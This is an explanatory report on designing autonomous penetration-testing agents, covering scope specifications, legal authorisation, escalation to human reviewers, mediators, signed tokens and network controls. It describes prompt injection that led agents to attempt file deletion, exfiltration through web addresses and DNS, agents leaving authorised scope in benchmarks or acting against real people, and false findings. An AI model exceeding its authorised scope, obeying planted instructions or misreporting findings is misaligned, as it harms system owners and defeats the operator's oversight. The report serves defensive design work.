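# Autonomous security-testing agents: limiting what they may do, escalating decisions to people, and securing the agents themselves

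## What these agents do and what can go wrong

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. A tester gathers information about the network, lists the services running on it, and tries to exploit a weakness. If that succeeds, the tester tries to gain higher privileges or reach neighbouring machines. The work is slow and requires skill, and the network keeps changing after the testers leave. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) cites a figure of one to two weeks for most engagements.

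Autonomous agents can test security all year round. An *agent* here is a language model that plans and takes a series of actions through software tools to test the security of computer systems. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. A *target* is a system the agent is testing.

Vulnerability scanners, which already run all year round, work through a fixed list of checks, such as whether a server runs a software version with a known flaw. The result of one check has little effect on the next. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) describes an intermediate generation of tools that combined scanner output with a map of the network to work out likely attack paths. Those tools still depended on databases and attack models that experts had already written. An agent chooses each step based on the last result.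 If it finds a password in a configuration file on one machine, it can try that password on another, a step that no fixed list of checks would include.

Scanning leaves many vulnerabilities for a tester to find. Lin and colleagues ran their study on a university network that already had monthly scanning, and ten professionals still found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. But because an agent is flexible, its operator cannot list in advance everything it might send.

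In this invented example, a payments company has 400 hosts (machines on its network). One agent tests the company's systems every night, and three reviewers decide the cases it may not settle alone. Each reviewer can decide 24 cases in an eight-hour day, at 20 minutes per case, so the team can decide at most 72 a day. If more than about one host in six produces a case on the same night, the reviewers fall behind.

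### The parts and the cycle

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, runs tools such as port scanners and web clients, holds the agent's memory and budget, and records its results. The agent logs in with credentials, which are accounts and keys. Memory is important to an agent's success. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed runs and attributed 58% of the failures to planning and the handling of stored information. In some of these runs, the agent found a password early on but had lost it by the time it needed it.

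One part of the harness, the *mediator*, checks each action that the model proposes and alone decides whether it runs. *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, describes such a check in the company's own testing system, where every action is compared with the authorised limits before execution. The last part is a human *reviewer*, who decides the cases that the agent hands over.

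At the payments company, one turn of the cycle might go like this:

1. Discover assets. The agent lists the hosts and services that answer on the network, and comes across a login page on a server that handles refunds.
2. Choose a test. From the page's make and version, and from notes of earlier nights, the model settles on a question: does the page still accept the manufacturer's default password?
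3. Run a tool. The model proposes a login attempt. The mediator checks the target, the action and the hour, then runs the attempt, holds it or refuses it.
4. Read the result. The server's reply comes back as text, and the model interprets it.
5. Record a finding. A *finding* is the agent's claim that a target has a particular weakness. It must cite a *receipt*, a stored piece of raw evidence such as the server's reply.
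6. Update the risk score. A *risk score* is a number that ranks a weakness or a system by how likely and how harmful an attack on it would be. A default password on a refunds server would go near the top.
7. Act or escalate. The agent goes on to the next test by itself, or it escalates. *Escalation* means handing a decision to a person and holding the action until that person answers. Here the next step would be to open customers' refund records with the account, and the agent escalates.

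Testing rarely moves through its phases in order. Rapid7 built its system to return to an earlier phase whenever a test uncovers something new, because human testers work that way. Lin and colleagues saw professional testers and an agent follow the same loop of scanning, picking a target, probing and exploiting. The agent started a separate sub-agent for each promising lead and ran up to eight at once, while one of the professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

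### How capable the agents are

The clearest recent evidence dates from December 2026 and comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, protected it with measures such as monitoring software on each machine and a dedicated workstation for administrators, and planted no route in. Models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the number of completed runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's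 hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was responding, and a router error let the models reach internal services directly. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

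Those reservations matter less to an operator testing its own network than to someone forecasting attacks, because an authorised tester may well start inside the network and has no need to hide. Other reservations matter more. Zero Energy was small, with no cloud identity services and no real users, so the agent had no live business to disrupt. It also had a single goal. An operator wants to know every way into its network, not just the one an attacker needs, and a model that reaches the goal by one route has shown little about the weaknesses elsewhere. Drawing on 81 papers, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a related warning in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* that test beds modelled on hacking contests tend to overestimate what agents can do on real systems.

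In an older experiment, Lin and colleagues had ten professionals and several agents test a live university network of about 8,000 hosts. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall in its better configuration, with 9 valid findings out of 11. A cheaper configuration also submitted 11 findings, but only 6 were valid. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. Lin and colleagues compared the cheaper configuration's $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but the configuration that came second cost $59. These are small counts from 2025 models, and newer models would probably do better, though Zero Energy did not measure false reports.

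Predictions of what agents cannot do have gone out of date quickly. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues wrote that novel exploitation requiring creative reasoning was beyond current models. By December, according to AISI, models were forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools. If an operator leaves an action unguarded because the current model is too weak to take it, the next model may be able to.

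### What a narrow scope means

The *scope* of a test is the set of systems, actions and times that the owner has authorised. The *rules of engagement* are the written agreement on the test's scope, forbidden actions, contacts and stopping conditions. Within these rules, the operator groups the agent's possible actions into *action classes*. The actions in a class are all allowed, all allowed after human approval, or all forbidden.

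A narrowly scoped agent can use a few tools to take a few kinds of action against a few targets, and its authority soon expires. At the payments company, a grant for one night might let the agent use a port scanner and a web client on the refunds servers, sending only requests that change nothing, with a credential that expires at 5 a.m.

One reason to give agents few targets is that they work better that way. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a test of four agents on 287 attack chains, with each chain set in networks of different sizes. Success was about 10 percentage points lower in the largest network than with no surrounding network, even though the agents knew which services to attack, and they spent much more effort on machines unrelated to the task. Rapid7, a vendor describing its own product, similarly reports that an agent given a whole engagement at once produced shallow, scattered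 results, so the company now splits the work into small pieces.

The argument for giving an agent few tools and few action classes is that good commands are hard to tell from bad ones. T Y and Nath call this the policy proximity problem. A permitted scan and a forbidden one may differ by a single digit in an address, so a filter that judges commands by their general meaning will have trouble separating them. With two tools and a handful of permitted requests, the mediator can check exact values. Short-lived authority reduces the risk that permissions outlast the reasons for them. A stolen credential is of little use after it expires, and an address that belonged to the company in March may belong to somebody else in June.

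A narrowly scoped agent can miss routes that a serious intrusion could take, because such intrusions often chain weaknesses across several systems. The models that solved Zero Energy, for example, combined what they had learned on different machines. An agent that may touch only the refunds servers cannot show that a flaw in the mail system leads to them. Narrow limits let the operator know what the agent can do on a given night, but they remove some of what makes it better than a scanner.

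### Three ways to fail

The agent can report problems that don't exist. ARTEMIS mistook "200 OK", the standard web reply for success, for a sign that it had logged in to servers with default passwords, and reported this as a finding. The logins had failed and the servers had returned the login page again, as a person looking at a browser would have seen at once. At the two ARTEMIS error rates, a full day's queue of 72 findings at the payments company would contain about 13 or about 33 false ones. The agent can also miss real problems. Eight of the ten professionals in the same study found a way to take over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS, which handled graphical pages badly, reported some minor faults in that page and moved on. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests on 8 simulated company networks that predates both Astra models, found that agents often overlooked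 hidden points of attack and gave different results when they repeated a run. A night with few or no findings at the payments company is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The agent can also go beyond its authority, even when its findings are correct and nobody is attacking it. The clearest example is contacting a system outside the scope. Lin and colleagues put the university's outside vendors, its cloud providers and any unlisted part of its own network off limits. But an agent can also overstep on a permitted target. A large scan can slow a service until customers notice, and a careless database test can alter or delete records. Lin and colleagues saw nothing of either kind, but a person watched every session, ready to end it, and the models were weaker than today's. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) refers to a later,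 more serious case, in which agents under evaluation went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

Someone else can also turn the agent to their own use. A testing agent has to read what its targets send back, and an attacker may control one of those targets. *Prompt injection* is text that someone plants in material the agent reads, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. T Y and Nath consider influence through what the agent reads the most realistic threat to agents in use. A thief might also take the agent's credentials or its list of unrepaired weaknesses, which at the payments company would amount to a guide for breaking in. An employee with access to the agent might use it on a system that nobody has agreed to test.

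These failures can look identical from the outside. Suppose the agent tries to log in to a server at a partner bank, which is outside its scope. It may have misread an address, followed a promising lead out of scope, or obeyed a line of text on a web page. A working mediator refuses the connection whatever the cause, but the operator still has to find the cause, because each one needs a different fix. The mediator can't catch a false report of a default password on the refunds server, because every action behind that report was within scope. Only a check of the receipt would expose the mistake.

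## Writing down what the agent may test and do

When the agent tries a default password on the refunds server, it does what a criminal would do, and this is lawful only because someone with the authority to permit it has done so. To keep the agent within that permission, the operator has to write it as a specification, a set of exact values that the mediator can compare with each proposed action.

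### What the law requires

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to programs or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The offence requires no damage or successful break-in, and the maximum sentence is two years. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access of that kind and has no consent to it from someone who is. Consent therefore covers only the kind of access agreed to, and an engineer who can log in to a server may have no right to let others attack it.

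A person commits a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, if they do an act they know is unauthorised and either intend it to impair a computer or are reckless about whether it will. The impairment can be temporary. Causing an act counts as doing it, which makes it hard for an operator to argue that only the agent acted. The knowledge requirement gives some protection to an operator whose agent unexpectedly exceeds its authorisation, but that protection would presumably weaken if the logs showed this happening every night and the operator changed nothing.

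The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as published by GovInfo, likewise covers intentional access without authorisation. It also covers people who are allowed to use a computer but use that access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to, so an agent with permission to log in may not be allowed to open every record. Victims can sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Those losses include the cost of responding to an offence and assessing damage, so a partner bank could reach that sum by investigating an intrusion that caused no damage.

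Courts have only begun to decide who "accesses" a computer when an agent acts for someone. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, considered an agent from the AI company Perplexity that acts for customers on Amazon's website. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the holding rests on the facts presented, which did not involve security testing. If courts treated testing agents the same way, the organisation that sends the agent would need permission to access the computers it tests, even if another company built the agent.

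UK law may change. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the government announced a reform in May 2026, and that campaigners want a statutory defence for legitimate security professionals. Until such a defence is in force, an operator should rely on written consent.

### Permission from each owner

Suppose that 350 of the payments company's 400 hosts are in its own data centre, 40 are virtual machines rented from a cloud provider, and 10 are devices that a supplier owns and manages. The company itself can authorise tests of the 350 hosts in its data centre. On the 40 virtual machines, it controls the software it installed, but the provider controls the underlying physical machines. Other customers share those machines, so a test that overloads one virtual machine may slow down another customer's. The company needs to read and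 follow the provider's testing terms. For example, Cloudflare, whose shared network sits in front of its customers' websites, has notification requirements for simulated denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a service with traffic.

The 10 devices need the supplier's written permission. NHIMG, a commercial training site, recommends listing assets by owner. It recommends including a third party's assets only if the third party has explicitly agreed and there is a practical way to get faults repaired.

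A working login does not replace the owner's permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have voluntarily given that party their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts.

### From a letter to a specification

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) starts from a short, typical engagement letter. The letter permits tests of all subdomains of example.com, using at most 10,000 web requests in total. These must be GET or HEAD requests, which normally read data. Reports may go only to the operator's dashboard.

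They turn this letter into a contract with a scope S, allowed effects E_allow, forbidden effects E_forbid, a budget B and a disclosure policy D. An action may run only if all of these hold:

- its target is in S;
- its type is in E_allow;
- it is not in E_forbid;
- it keeps the running total within B;
- any data it is declared to send goes where D permits.

The budget check depends on what has already happened, so it allows the 10,000th request but blocks the next. David and colleagues leave time windows out of their formal model, so an operator has to add the permitted hours and an expiry date.

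The payments company could produce its own specification in five steps:

1. List every asset with its owner, and file the owner's written consent beside it. The consent should mention the agent, because Strobes' *Best Practices for AI Penetration Testing* warns that an agreement covering human testers does not automatically cover whatever an agent decides to do.
2. Replace each general phrase with exact values. "Out of hours" becomes two clock times and a time zone.
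3. Put the remaining ambiguities to the owner and write down the answers.
4. Before the first run, check that the controls refuse some targets known to be out of scope, as Sprocket Security's *A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents* requires.
5. Have the owner sign the final version, and repeat the process when it expires or the network changes.

| Field | Entry at the payments company |
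|---|---|
| Assets and owners | 350 hosts of its own and 40 rented ones, each with a name, an address and a responsible manager |
| Excluded assets | The supplier's 10 devices; everything belonging to the partner bank |
| Permitted techniques | Port scans, web requests that read pages, default-password attempts |
| Forbidden effects | Changed or deleted records, locked accounts, interrupted services |
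| Hours | 11 p.m. to 5 a.m., London time |
| Request rates | 10 requests a second to any host; one password attempt per account per hour |
| Data | May read pages and version numbers; may keep server replies as receipts, with card numbers masked |
| Contacts | The duty engineer, the cloud provider's security desk, the manager who can stop the test |
| Expiry | The specification after 90 days; each night's credential at 5 a.m. |

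These entries set the outer limit, and each night's grant can be narrower. The first rate comes from a sample instruction from Strobes. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* sets the second, which applies to trying passwords across many accounts. Many systems lock an account after several quick failures, so a slow rate protects users from being locked out.

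The specification lists both names and addresses because Inspectiv's *Scoping Like a Boss* warns that cloud providers often reassign addresses. It lists both techniques and effects because a permitted technique can have a forbidden effect. For example, a GET request is meant only to read data, but a badly built website may delete a record when it receives one. David and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the content of permitted requests or mistakes in the contract. If someone types the partner bank's address into the asset list by mistake, the mediator will treat that address as in scope.

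An operator who buys an agent should also check that the product can apply every field. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a testing agent that customers cannot schedule. The agent has built-in traffic limits, but customers cannot set how many requests it sends at once.

### Cases a short letter leaves open

The agent may find a web address that ends in the company's domain name but is not on the list. Such a subdomain may look as if it belongs to the company when it does not. David and colleagues point out that it may lead to a third party's content delivery network, a set of shared servers that hold copies of websites. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes a model that estimates the probability that a discovered asset is in scope and sends doubtful cases to a person. In its example, the scope excludes "staging.example.com", and "internal-staging.example.com"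 might score 0.55. The model always gives the same answer to the same question, but it can still be wrong about who owns a server.

Sprocket Security's simpler rule is to log assets outside the scope without testing them. The payments company could apply this rule to every unlisted host until an employee confirms who owns it. New servers would then go untested for a day or so. Products may behave differently by default. In Escape's *ASM Scope Management*, web applications discovered by its AI testing get the status "monitored" by default, and that default comes before the check for third-party ownership in the order of precedence. A buyer should find out whether "monitored" permits active tests.

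A redirect to another company needs a new decision about whether it is in scope. In David and colleagues' example, the agent requests a page on an authorised server, which redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The first request is within scope, but following the redirect would not be. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) warns that if the scope exists only as text in the agent's instructions, the operator may not learn that the agent crossed a legal line until they read the report.

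The company may use a login service that an outside firm runs for many customers. The agent has to contact this service to sign in to the company's applications. The specification can permit ordinary sign-ins with named test accounts and forbid any other use of the service, including password guessing, unless the outside firm agrees to it.

On a production database, which holds live customer records, the agent should do only what is needed to prove a weakness. If a web form lets visitors send commands to the database, the agent can prove it just by reading the database software's version number. AWS says its own agent does this instead of deleting a table. Even a read can slow down a busy database, so the company should first try the test on a copy with invented records. A person should approve the exact query before the agent runs it on the live database.

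An agent may be allowed to download tools from internet systems that it is not allowed to test, so the specification needs one list of systems the agent may test and another of systems it may only contact, with a purpose for each. AWS makes a similar distinction between "target" and "accessible" addresses. The second list should be short, because a download request can also carry data out. David and colleagues show a GET request that would send findings to an attacker by including them in the web address. An operator can remove most of this risk by downloading and checking the tools beforehand and keeping them on an internal server.

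### The three action classes

*REGARD* (2023), a system of rules for software that responds to intrusions, already used the same three classes. The payments company could sort its agent's actions like this:

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List services on authorised hosts | Allowed | It changes nothing, and the rate limit protects slow machines |
| Try a default password at the permitted rate | Allowed | One failure does little harm, and a success is already a finding |
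| Record the name of an unlisted host | Allowed | The agent sends nothing to that host |
| Use a password found on one machine to enter another | After approval | It may open systems that the owner did not have in mind |
| Open customers' refund records | After approval | The successful login may already prove the weakness |
| Query the live refunds database | After approval | A bad query could delay refunds |
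| Alter records or overload a service | Forbidden | The damage may be permanent, and a smaller test can usually show the flaw |
| Test a system outside the scope | Forbidden | The company has no authority to permit it |

A reviewer cannot release a forbidden action. That takes a new specification, signed by an owner who is entitled to give the permission.

Some of these rows are open to dispute. Strobes would require a person to approve every login attempt and would prohibit access to data, whereas Praetorian authorises default-password guessing in advance. If the agent made one login attempt on each of the 390 authorised hosts, Strobes's rule would create 390 cases, more than five days' work for the three reviewers. That workload is a good reason to allow slow login attempts without individual approval, but it doesn't justify allowing actions whose harm a rate limit cannot contain.

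### How much to approve in advance

SecureLayer7, which sells security testing, describes autonomous tests that run within preset authorisation, targets and safety limits, "without a human in the loop during the run". AWS's agent works in much the same way. Customers cannot preview its plan, but they can watch the logs and stop it. However, AWS recommends running any penetration test only in a pre-production environment, a copy of the system that serves no real customers, because a test may interfere with the business in unforeseen ways. The payments company tests live hosts every night, so AWS's design is little reason to give the company's agent the same freedom.

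The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, takes the opposite view. Its *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) states that the system "must not be fully autonomous" and calls for human approval of any ambiguous or high-risk action and of any step after a successful break-in.

The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, falls between these positions. It has four levels of autonomy, and its requirements include both pre-approved categories of action and mandatory human decisions before irreversible actions. The standard is at version 0.1.0, and OWASP has no body that certifies compliance.

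Commercial interests are present throughout the debate. SecureLayer7 gains if buyers accept unattended runs. Strobes recommends more human review and sells a service in which its own staff do part of the preparation. The Cloud Security Alliance's article names no author, quotes a former tester for the security company Synack, and ends by promoting a webinar on AI testing. Astra, which sells penetration testing, urges buyers in *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* to use the OWASP standard and cites one of the standard's project leads. Sprocket Security acknowledges that its framework has had no independent validation across vendors. Both sides argue mostly from experience and principle, without a measured comparison of how often each approach causes harm.

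The main argument for approving more actions in advance is that it avoids delay. If the payments company's reviewers work by day, an action that the mediator holds at 2 a.m. cannot run until the following night. An attack path with four such steps would take five nights, while a real intruder would not wait. The argument against is that the owner would be approving actions nobody has seen yet, chosen by a model that the vendor may replace next month.

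*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets autonomy for each action rather than for the agent as a whole. It gives the most autonomy to actions that software can undo quickly and whose results an independent check can verify, provided that other risks are also low. An agent can therefore have more autonomy when generating exploits against an isolated copy than against a live server. For the payments company, this supports letting the agent experiment freely on the copy and requiring approval for risky steps on live hosts. To reduce the time spent waiting for approval, a reviewer could approve a small group of steps at once, such as trying one discovered password on six named servers before 5 a.m.

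## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The payments company could put its whole specification in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, as other teams have done. When Lin and colleagues ran their agent on the university network, its prompt listed the permitted address ranges and included the instruction "Do NOT access or test any address outside the defined scope." The agent instructions in *ATOBench* (2026), a test of how such agents verify weaknesses, limit the scope to one website "unless the prompt explicitly expands scope", so anyone who can write to that prompt can widen the limit.

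### Why a prompt is only a request

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, call such an instruction "a request rather than a control". They argue that it can fail because of random variation in the model's output, lost context, or instructions planted in what the agent reads.

A language model chooses its output partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. If each action a model proposes has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of scope, and it proposes 1,000 actions a night, there is a 63% chance of at least one violation that night. This rate can also change without notice. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, planted a request to delete files and compared two deployments that the provider ran under the name GPT-4.1. With the same kind of prompt, one attempted the deletion in 16 of 74 trials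 and the other in 1 of 126.

An agent loses context because its model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Noumi and colleagues calculate that a model with room for 200,000 word fragments, 12,000 of them taken up by standing instructions, starts to lose its earliest results in the seventh phase of work if each phase adds 28,000. The standing instructions stay in place, so a scope written there would survive, but the agent would lose what it learned along the way, such as an engineer's message that a server belongs to a supplier. Models also recall some parts of a long text poorly, so an instruction can lose its influence even while it is still in the text.

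It is hard to write a prompt that guards against planted instructions, because wording that stops one attack may not stop the next. Leong found that GPT-5.5 never carried out a deletion order presented as an urgent system override, but carried out a calm request for routine maintenance in 84% of trials.

Agents also break limits when nobody is attacking them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 security tasks that they could complete only by leaving the stated scope. The best model stayed within scope in 86.7% of runs and the worst in 34.4%. Stating the scope in a formal brief with numbered rules instead of a casual message made no significant difference, so better drafting is unlikely to solve the problem. These rates describe a worst case, since real tests usually offer some permitted way to make progress.

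### The mediator and its ancestor

Noumi and colleagues define the mediator as a function g. It takes a proposed action a and compares its target with the authorised scope D:

g(a) = 1 if target(a) is in D, and 0 otherwise.

The harness runs the action only if g(a) = 1, a rule that does not depend on the model. A model that has made a mistake or is following an attacker's instructions can still only propose actions, and every proposal goes through the same check. Noumi and colleagues conclude that the probability of executing an out-of-scope action is zero for every possible model. They deduce this from the definition and report no measured violation rates.

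The idea is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

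- nobody can tamper with it;
- it checks every attempt, without exception;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used these requirements to show why GCOS III, an operating system of the time, could not be certified as secure. Much of its code ran with the memory checks suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

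In a testing agent, the model takes the place of the hostile program. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that meets the requirements by being the only route from the model to its tools, running as a separate process, and applying fixed rules that engineers can test one by one. *Agenra* (2026) takes verification further with a core written in Lean, a language that lets programmers prove that code behaves as specified. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), a fixed policy outside the model is now the dominant defence for agents in general.

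### One call, step by step

Suppose that at 1 a.m. the agent proposes running a web-testing tool against the login form on the refunds server. In Noumi and colleagues' algorithm, the mediator handles the call like this:

1. Log the request. The mediator does this before deciding anything, so that refused attempts also leave a record.
2. Check the scope. If the refunds server is not on the list, the mediator returns "out of scope" and nothing else happens.
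3. Check the budget. If the tool has already used its time for the session, the mediator refuses with a different label.
4. Clean the arguments. The proposal may name the refunds server as its target but include a second address in one of the tool's options. The mediator rejects it.
5. Run the tool with a deadline. This is the cap for a single call or the time left in the session, whichever is shorter.
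6. Record the result. The mediator logs the time used and a digital fingerprint of the output. If the deadline cut the run short, it marks that part of the test as incomplete, so that an unfinished test does not look like a clean one.
7. Return the result as data. The mediator puts markers around the server's reply to show that it is material to examine. A model may still obey text inside such markers, which is why Noumi and colleagues also deny tools to the component that reads untrusted text.

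The payments company needs another check after step 2, covering the hour and the action class. Noumi and colleagues' mediator only runs or refuses actions, but the company's must also be able to hold them for a reviewer. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that can hold an agent's actions before they take effect, and says the monitor must tell the agent when a held action is refused. Otherwise the agent may carry on as if the action had happened.

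Failed calls should still use up the budget. *Agenra* counts an attempt against its quota even if the tool fails, because the outcome may be unknown. At the payments company, a password attempt that ends in a broken connection may still have reached the server, so it should count towards the limit of one per account per hour.

### The signed authorisation token

The mediator needs a copy of the scope that nobody can change without detection. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* puts the scope in a signed token, a short file whose cryptographic signature no longer matches if anyone changes the contents. The idea goes back to what Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called a capability, "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object.

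| Field | Entry for one night at the payments company |
|---|---|
| Issuer: whose key signed the token | The manager responsible for the refunds servers |
| Audience: which harness may use it | The nightly testing harness |
| Engagement | Refunds test |
| Operator | The security team |
| Scope: hosts, address ranges or web address prefixes | Twelve refunds servers |
| Ceiling: the most serious action and risk allowed | Requests that change nothing |
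| Environment | Live systems |
| Start and expiry | 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. |
| Nonce: a number for one use only | A new random number |

The mediator admits an action only if all of these hold:

- the signature is valid under the issuer's key;
- the current time is between the start and the expiry;
- the nonce is fresh, so nobody is replaying an old token;
- the audience field names this harness;
- the target and action are within the token's limits;
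- the target and action are also within the harness's local settings.

Both the token and the local settings must allow an action, so the settings can only remove permissions. If one of the twelve servers is under repair, the duty engineer can use the settings to exclude it from testing for the night. If someone adds the partner bank's address to the settings, the mediator still blocks access because the token does not include that address.

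A session must not be able to widen its own limits, because the reasons for doing so would come from the model and the text it reads, and an attacker may control that text. Someone who wants a wider scope has to ask the issuer for a new token. Narrowing the limits carries no such risk, so software can do it automatically. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) models a monitor that takes certain tools away from an agent after the agent reads untrusted content. The payments company could use such a monitor to withdraw the agent's access to stored passwords after it opens a page that outsiders can edit.

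The type of signature determines who can create a token. The implementation in *From Capability to Assurance* signs tokens with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check signatures. A harness that can check such a token can also forge one, so the signature does not prove that the owner agreed. The paper recommends that the owner keep a private signing key and give the harness only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. It also recommends short token lifetimes and a list of cancelled tokens. A signature gives no protection if part of the harness skips the check, and the paper reports that its harness scanned a main target outside its grant for this reason.

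### Blocking outbound traffic by default

The mediator may have bugs, so network rules provide a second layer. A firewall outside the agent's machine blocks every outgoing connection except those on a list. At the payments company, the list would contain the 390 authorised hosts and the internal server that holds the agent's tools. The harness needs a connection to the model's provider, but the environment where the tools run does not. Shah's *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design* describes this separation in a commercial testing agent. The part that plans the test runs apart from the part that executes it, and the executing part cannot access the planning part's secrets.

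The rules also have to cover DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup can carry data out of the network inside the name being looked up, even when the firewall blocks every web request. Aikido intercepts both web traffic and DNS lookups, and its agents can look up only domains on the allowlist.

Shah mentions one agent that followed an application's behaviour towards a customer's production systems until the network layer blocked the request. This is a vendor's account of a single event, so it gives little evidence of how often agents stray or how often the block works. AWS also blocks requests at the network layer, and requires customers to prove that they control each target by adding a given text to the domain's DNS records or publishing it at a given web address. This proves control of the domain name, but not that everyone the test might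 affect has agreed to it. AWS leaves the customer responsible for getting that agreement.

Two layers help most when they do not share the same faults. If the mediator and the firewall both load an asset list that includes the partner bank's address by mistake, both will let the agent reach the bank. The payments company could have its network team write the firewall rules from the team's own records and investigate any differences from the asset list. The firewall cannot replace the mediator, because a simple firewall checks only addresses and ports and cannot distinguish a page request from a password attempt.

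### How long a tool may run

Some security tools keep searching for as long as the harness lets them. Noumi and colleagues describe a scan that normally took under an hour but once ran for six, because a single tool kept investigating one parameter. They model such running times with a Pareto distribution, in which most runs are short but a few are extremely long. If X is the time a tool would take without a cap, the probability that it is still running after x minutes is

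P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for x ≥ m.

Here m is the shortest possible running time, and α sets how quickly long runs become rare. If α is 1 or less and the operator doesn't cap running time, the average running time is infinite, so the operator has no finite average cost to plan for.

Suppose a completed run is worth v and each minute of running costs c. With a cap of β minutes, the expected gain U is the value of finishing times the chance of finishing, minus the expected running cost:

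U(β) = v × P(X ≤ β) − c × E[min(X, β)].

The best cap is where a slightly longer one stops increasing the gain. Differentiating U with respect to β gives

U′(β) = (m / β)^α × (αv / β − c).

The last bracket is positive when β is below αv / c and negative when it is above. As long as this value exceeds m, the best cap is therefore

β = αv / c.

The formula weighs the chance that a tool will finish against the time spent waiting. A tool still running after β minutes has a chance of about α / β of finishing in the next minute. If α = 0.5 and a completed run is worth 60 minutes of running time, the cap is 0.5 × 60 = 30 minutes. After 10 minutes, the chance of finishing in the next minute is about 5%, so waiting that minute gains an expected 3 minutes' worth of running time. After 30 minutes, the chance is about 1.7% and the expected gain equals the minute spent waiting, and from then on it is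 smaller.

Small errors in the cap do little harm. If the shortest run takes 2 minutes, a 30-minute cap lets about 74% of runs finish, with an expected gain equal to the cost of running for 31 minutes. A 50-minute cap would reduce that gain by about 1 minute and a 10-minute cap by about 5, so an unsure operator should set the cap too high rather than too low. The estimates behind the formula are less certain, because each tool has its own α, which the operator must work out from past runs, and the value of a completed test is largely a matter of judgement.

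A cap on each call does not limit the total. If a tool ran for 30 minutes on each of the 390 hosts, one after another, it would take 195 hours, and the payments company has only six hours a night. Noumi and colleagues therefore add a ceiling for the whole session and a separate limit on the number of turns the planning model may take. They also reserve 5% to 10% of the session's budget so the agent can still report what it did not cover.

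A time cap controls the company's costs and does little to protect the target. At the permitted 10 requests a second, a 30-minute run can send 18,000 requests to one server. A slow database query may also keep running on the server after the tool stops.

### When the guarantee holds

Noumi and colleagues' zero probability depends on the mediator correctly identifying each request's actual destination, and on every request passing through the mediator. Both are harder to achieve than the formula implies.

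A request may reach a different host from the one in its written address. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* calls it a common failure for an agent to follow a redirect or a DNS answer to a host outside the scope. The mediator can handle redirects by turning off automatic following in the web client and treating each new address as a new proposal. DNS is harder because if the mediator looks up a name and approves the address, and the tool then looks up the name again, whoever controls the name can give a different answer. To prevent this, the mediator can look up the name once, check the address, and connect to that exact address itself.

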